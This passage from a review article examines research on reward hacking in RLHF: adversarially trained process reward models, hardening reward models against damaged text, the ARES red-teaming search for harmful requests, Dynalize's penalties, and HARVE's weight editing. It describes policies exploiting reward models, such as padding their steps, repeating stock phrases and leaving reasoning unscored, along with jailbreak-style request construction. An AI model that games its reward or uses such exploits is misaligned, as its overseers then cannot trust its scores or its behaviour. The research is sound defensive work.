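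With this mixture, a PRM could do well in training just by distinguishing the attacker's style from that of the reference solutions, a problem Kirchner and colleagues described. In the main tests, however, the PRM guided separate solvers, whose steps came from neither source. Each solver could sample a step up to five times, and the PRM's verdicts informed the choice. A PRM that recognised only the attacker's style would have helped little there.

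The headline result is an average gain in solver accuracy of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, which was outside the training distribution. Several of the averages in the preprint's main table do not match the scores beside them, so the individual scores are a safer guide. This table gives APRM's score minus that of ReST-MCTS, in percentage points:

| Solver | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC | Mean |
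|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.8 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The mean gain is 2.3 points over all 20 comparisons, 3.1 on JEEBench and 5.2 on OlympiadBench, so the figure of 5.3 may belong to OlympiadBench. The largest discrepancy is for Gemma-3-27B, where the preprint's averages are 85.2 for APRM and 72.6 for ReST-MCTS. No weighting of the benchmarks could produce that gap of 12.6 points, because the largest gap on any one of them is 6.4. The preprint's conclusion that ReST-MCTS stops helping as solvers get larger rests on the same faulty average.

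The last two columns may have the wrong headings. The 2025 AIME exams had 30 questions in total, so scores should normally be multiples of 3.3 points. In the preprint, the prompting baselines' scores fit that pattern in the AMC column but not in the AIME25 column. On a 30-question test, a difference of one to three points is less than one question.

The individual scores support the claim that APRM helps most on unfamiliar problems, which Juneja and colleagues also emphasise in their ICML 2026 summary. On MATH500, which comes from the same source as the training data, APRM did no better than ReST-MCTS with any solver. It did better with all four solvers on JEEBench and OlympiadBench. On SciBench, which contains university science problems, it led ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points. With the smallest solver, however, a prompting method that explores several lines of reasoning scored 47.6%, against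 43.2% for APRM.

The researchers also adapted Adv-RM to single steps, using two PRMs trained on human labels with different random seeds. With GPT-OSS-120B, this version scored lower than APRM on every benchmark, for example 62.4% against 70.3% on JEEBench. Adv-RM was designed to score whole responses, and the adapted version had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Adv-RM performs in its original setting.

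### Using the PRM as a training reward

These gains come from guiding a solver while it works on a problem, and the solver itself does not change. APRM's developers did not test it in RLHF. They did run one reinforcement learning experiment on MATH, in which Gemma-3-12B earned reward for a correct final answer and for the PRM's scores on its steps:

| Training reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
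|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Correct final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| With ReST-MCTS | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| With APRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS is larger here than in the guided tests, and it extends to MATH500. The experiment shows that the PRM's scores can improve a policy, but it did not test for reward hacking. The reward for correct answers would have limited how much a policy could gain by earning high PRM scores with bad reasoning, whereas the failures in *Reward Under Attack* arose when policies optimized a PRM's scores.

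The reward was also exploitable because it added up the PRM's probabilities over all the steps. Ten steps that the PRM considers 60% likely to be correct earn 6 points, while five steps at 95% earn 4.75. A policy could raise its reward by splitting its work into more steps or adding unnecessary ones, even if the PRM judged every step accurately. Juneja and colleagues do not report whether the solutions grew longer.

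## Whether retraining on discovered failures prevents reward hacking

In the studies described earlier, retraining the reward model on an attacker's responses limited reward hacking but did not end it. Adv-RM mainly delayed it, and RM-FT, the variant Beigi and colleagues tested, reduced it.

Three 2026 studies add failures from other sources to the reward model's training data. In two, policies trained with the retrained reward model did better. In the third, Dynalize, the policy hacked the retrained reward model too.

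### Training on damaged text

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* treats reward models as one kind of text-scoring model, alongside the models that rank search results. A program rather than a language model creates the failures, by altering responses from the preference data in four ways:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
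- HotFlip uses the reward model's gradients to choose a token replacement that should raise the score.
- Content injection adds an unrelated sentence.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token inside the network, in the direction that most increases the training loss.

The quality check for the first three is an assumption that such damage never improves a response. Training adds a penalty whenever the damaged version scores higher than the original:

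penalty = w × max(0, r(damaged) − r(original))²

where w sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 2.0 and the damaged version 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the damaged version scores 1.5, the penalty is zero, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing the scores apart. A wrong label therefore does limited harm. If deleting a redundant word improves a response, this penalty pushes the reward model only towards scoring the two versions equally. PGD needs no new labels, because the reward model just has to keep ranking the original human pair correctly.

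The program damages the text again for every batch, so HotFlip and PGD always target the reward model's current weights. It applies one of the three kinds of edit, chosen at random, to each response, and applies PGD to every response. One of the two preference datasets contains about 80,000 pairs, so the reward model trained on well over 100,000 damaged responses.

The researchers then attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model by editing rejected responses, in up to 512 steps, to make them outscore the chosen ones. Training reduced the success rate of simple edits from 93% to 63% and that of HotFlip from 95% to 65%. A third attack, which swaps in words that fit the context, was not part of the training. Its success rate fell only from 99% to 97%, although it needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49.

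### Small gains in RLHF at both KL settings

For the main RLHF comparison, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies for roughly 640 steps, with two settings of the KL penalty and two strengths of adversarial training. Gemini 3 Flash judged the finished policies on 1,774 prompts, reading each pair of responses in both orders. These are the results against policies trained with the ordinary reward model:

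| Adversarial training | KL penalty (β) | Hardened model's policy wins | Tie | Ordinary model's policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. On the judge's scale from −2 to 2, they average 0.07 points with the weaker KL penalty and 0.10 with the stronger one.

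Ordinary measures of the reward models barely predicted these gains. Medium-strength training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 66.9% to 67.8%. High-strength training raised it only to 67.1% and made the loss on held-out preference pairs slightly worse (0.158 against 0.157), yet the resulting policies were about as good. At 3 billion parameters, both strengths reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%. The researchers conclude that robustness has benefits that static measures don't capture. However, static performance fell very little, so this is weak evidence that a developer should accept a clearly less accurate reward model in exchange for robustness.

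The researchers also infer that hardening reduced reward hacking, partly because the policies trained with hardened reward models stayed closer to the starting model. But the policies trained with the ordinary reward model show little sign of hacking it. Against the original Llama model, such a policy won 52.5% of comparisons and lost 40.3% with the stronger KL penalty, and won 55.5% and lost 39.2% with the weaker one. If optimisation had already begun to reduce the quality of these policies, weakening the penalty would probably have made them worse. The hardened reward models' advantage was also no larger with the weaker penalty, where protection from hacking should matter most. The experiment therefore supports the claim that hardening can produce a better policy, but it doesn't show what happens once a policy trained with an ordinary reward model starts to get worse.

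### ARES: cases where both models fail

Most of the attackers in earlier sections search for bad responses to given prompts. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also searches for the prompts. It looks for harmful requests that the policy complies with and harmful answers that the reward model scores highly. The worst case is a request on which both models fail, because RLHF then rewards the policy for complying.

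An 8-billion-parameter language model called the Safety Mentor writes the cases. The researchers chose a version with its refusals removed. Each case goes through four steps:

1. The Safety Mentor combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a request. In one example, a forensics expert asks for a realistic deepfake for a courtroom demonstration.
2. It writes a harmful answer and a safe one, and a separate filter discards requests that are not really harmful.
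3. The policy answers the request, and a judge model rates the answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (extremely harmful).
4. The reward model scores the Safety Mentor's harmful and safe answers.

The first 500 rounds choose the components at random. After that, ARES favours components that have worked before. Each success multiplies a component's weight by

1 + 0.2 × (harm rating / 5) + 0.2 × min(reward model's score / 40, 1)

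so a harm rating of 5 and a score of 20 would raise the weight by 30%. A cap stops any component from dominating, and related components also gain weight. This adaptive search mattered. The final policy refused 95% of the requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, compared with 88% when ARES chose components uniformly.

The preference labels come mainly from the Safety Mentor's instructions, since it wrote one answer to be harmful and the other to be safe. REFORM also labels answers by source, but it is easier to tell compliance from refusal than to tell a slightly worse answer from a better one. Three security researchers checked the judge's ratings on 100 cases and agreed with all of its "safe" ratings and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. This agreement supports the judge's ratings of the policy's answers but doesn't test the pairs that the Safety Mentor wrote.

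### Repairing the reward model before the policy

Liang and colleagues collected 4,000 failures and first fine-tuned the reward model on the cases it had scored wrongly, together with general preference data and examples of harmless requests that a model should answer. They then trained the policy against the new reward model, using the requests that had elicited harmful answers and the same two kinds of general data. If they had trained the policy first, it would have learned from scores that still favoured some harmful answers.

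The reward model was a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 94.8% to 95.5%, almost entirely because of the safety category, while its chat and reasoning scores hardly changed. Its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on one set of dangerous requests but fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained with RLHF for helpfulness. The table compares the full method with two alternatives. One uses 10,800 pairs from an existing safety dataset to repair both the policy and the reward model. The other trains the policy on 3,000 of ARES's requests but keeps the original reward model.

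| Measure | Before repair | Existing safety data | ARES, original reward model | ARES, repaired reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject: harmful requests refused | 79% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| HarmBench: harmful requests refused | 75% | 88% | 86% | 95% |
| XSTest: harmless requests refused | 7% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| MMLU: general knowledge | 48% | 61% | 58% | 56% |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 80% | 77% | 81% | 82% |

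The repair made the policy much safer with little loss of ability. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 52.0% to 51.8%. The policy wrongly refused 10% of the time when the repair data included harmless requests and 19% of the time when it didn't.

Much of the improvement did not depend on repairing the reward model. Training only the policy on ARES's requests, with the original reward model, achieved 15 of the 18 points gained on StrongReject and 11 of the 20 gained on HarmBench. Repairing the reward model probably also helped. The full method used more cases overall, but even with only 2,000 it reached 91% on HarmBench, compared with 86% for policy-only training with 3,000.

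A second search of the repaired system succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. Liang and colleagues say most of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests. However, the second search used the same method as the first and tested a finished policy rather than one still in training. Policy training took only an hour and a half on eight A100 processors, and the researchers did not track whether the policy's quality would eventually fall as its reward kept rising.

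### Dynalize: penalties that change during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) find failures while training a policy with ordinary RLHF. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score for undesirable behaviors as they appear.

Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for faults in the responses that scored above average for their prompt, since those are the ones that training reinforces. If it finds the same fault in responses to at least two prompts, it can write a penalty for it. A second pass removes duplicates. A smaller language model then checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

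r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

If a counselling reply scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties, its reward falls to 0.4, which is less than the reward for a reply that scores 0.9 and triggers none. Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

The quality check is therefore GLM 5.2's judgment that a repeated habit makes responses worse. Many of the habits are harmless in a single response. For example, a counsellor can reasonably begin a reply with "Okay", but when the policy was trained with the reward model alone, about 60% of its replies came to begin that way. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot measure how common a habit has become across conversations, but GLM 5.2 is given a sample of replies together.

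### Results in counselling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In counselling, the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' annotations, and the test was MindEval, in which a language model rates conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. In creative writing, the reward model had learned from human preferences between stories, and another benchmark, EQ-Bench, rated the policy's stories from 0 to 100. The late figures average the checkpoints from steps 150 to 200:

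| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Dynalize produced less reward but a higher peak benchmark score, which fell much less afterwards. By the end of ordinary training, almost all the creative-writing stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

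Part of Dynalize's advantage comes from less formulaic writing. Late in training, its counselling score is 0.15 points above the best checkpoint from ordinary training, and the largest of the gain's five components is the rating for natural, unrepetitive language. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. When two other models judged the same counselling conversations, Dynalize still had a late advantage. No people rated the results, and the counselling comparison uses one run of each method.

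The method also requires the judge to read all 512 responses at every step, or about 100,000 in a full run. It responds to failures only after they appear. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose under Dynalize too, until a penalty explicitly covered that opening.

Ordinary training also led to reward hacking in longer conversations, where the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. This happened even though the reward model was given the earlier replies and might have penalized the repetition.

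### Why retraining on the same habits failed

Baldo and colleagues used the list of 20 bad counselling habits and the thousands of examples that Dynalize had produced to test whether a retrained reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. In each new preference pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. The rejected response answered the same prompt and triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original set of about 30,000.

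Retraining raised the reward model's test accuracy only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a new policy was trained against the retrained model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Adding Dynalize's penalties to the retrained model's reward again gave better results.

Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will find new exploits after a developer corrects the old ones. They describe the penalties from the new run as mostly different from the earlier set, but at least six of the 15 closely match earlier ones. Both sets include penalties for asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words before a question, and explaining at length the clinical reasons for a suggestion. Either the retrained reward model still favoured these habits, or GLM 5.2 tends to find the same faults in any counselling reply. The accuracy figure cannot distinguish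 between these explanations, because the test set consists of ordinary comparisons. Scoring matched replies with and without each habit, before and after retraining, would be a more direct test.

The way the researchers built the pairs could explain why the old behaviors persisted. The rejected response did not have to score higher than the chosen one. Since the chosen response came from the top quarter, the original reward model probably ranked many of the pairs correctly already. Such pairs change the model little under the Bradley-Terry loss, so the 15,000 pairs may have corrected far fewer than 15,000 errors.

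The new pairs may also have taught the reward model to overrate brevity, which could easily happen when a model learns to penalize padding. Many of the original penalties are for wordy replies, so the chosen responses were probably shorter on average. One of the new penalties is for replies of a word or two, such as "Night.", that end a conversation without warmth.

### Comparing the designs

| | Damaged text | ARES | Dynalize's retraining |
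|---|---|---|---|
| Source of failures | A program that edits existing responses | A language model that writes requests and answers | A policy during ordinary RLHF |
| Number | Over 100,000 damaged responses | 4,000 cases, including some that fooled only the policy | About 15,000 pairs |
| Does each example have to expose a scoring error? | Yes, for the penalty to apply | Yes, for the cases used on the reward model | No |
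| New search after retraining | Continuous during training, then attacks on a finished model, but no further retraining | One more search, but no further retraining | A new policy run, but no further retraining |
| How the policy was tested | Comparison of finished policies | Refusals and abilities of the finished policy | Benchmark scores throughout training |

Differences between the tests probably explain much of the apparent conflict. Only the Dynalize experiment tracked policies long enough to show quality falling while the reward rose. If its researchers had tested the policy trained with the retrained reward model when its quality peaked, they might have reported success as well. They also don't say whether the decline came later than with the original reward model. A delay would match the result for Adv-RM.

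ARES also had an easier target. It measured whether a policy refuses harmful requests, and the new training pairs taught the reward model to favour those refusals. A good counselling reply has many qualities, and a policy can exploit any that the reward model misjudges.

The two more successful designs both trained the reward model on its own scoring errors, as did Adv-RM. This is a plausible reason for the difference in results, but no experiment has varied it while keeping everything else fixed. The source and number of failures explain the difference less well. Dynalize's examples came from the same kind of policy that the new reward model had to withstand, so they should have been the most relevant, and there were more of them than in ARES. Training on damaged text helped, even though such text looks least like the output of a normal policy.

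One round of retraining may also be too few. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a simulated experiment in which researchers repeatedly updated the reward model with new feedback and then optimised the policy again. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, though the gains became smaller. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, while restarting from the base policy was more reliable. Dynalize's retraining corresponds to one round of this process, with a language model's criticisms in place of fresh preference labels. Several more rounds, using only pairs that the current reward model ranks wrongly, would be a fairer test of whether retraining can prevent hacking.

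### HARVE: editing the final layer

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) corrects a reward model without retraining it. The last layer of a typical reward model computes a weighted sum of its final activations, and HARVE changes only the weights in that sum.

It starts from pairs of a good ("gold") answer and a "hacked" version with one deliberate flaw. For legal and compliance questions, lawyers drafted or revised the gold answers, GPT-5-mini added the flaws without changing the length much, and law students reviewed the pairs. HARVE selects the pairs on which the reward model scores the hacked answer higher and averages the change in activations from gold to hacked. This gives one direction for each type of flaw. The edit is then

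new weights = w − α × (the part of w that lies along those directions)

The simplified reward model from the section on ARA has one activation for useful advice and one for praise, and its score is 1 plus their sum. If a gold answer has activations (2, 0) and a hacked one has (1, 3), they score 3 and 5. With α = 1, the weights change from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.4), and both answers score 3.4. With α = 1.25, the weights become (1.25, 0.25), and the gold answer scores 3.5 while the hacked one scores 3.0. Setting α to 1 produces only a tie on such pairs, which helps explain why the best values for the eight reward models in the study all lay between 1.1 and 2.5.

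On the types of flaw chosen for correction, the eight original reward models scored the gold answer higher in 62% of test pairs on average. Fine-tuning on a mixture of general preference data and the benchmark's training pairs raised this to 70%, while HARVE raised it to 86%. On other types of flaw, three of the eight models became worse, by at most two percentage points. The weak result from fine-tuning is another sign that adding examples of a failure to the training data does not guarantee a fix, although this training set had only about 160 such pairs.

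HARVE needs access to the network's activations and examples of each flaw. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the edited reward models, so it is unknown whether the edit would delay reward hacking or lead the policy to exploit flaws that the examples did not cover.
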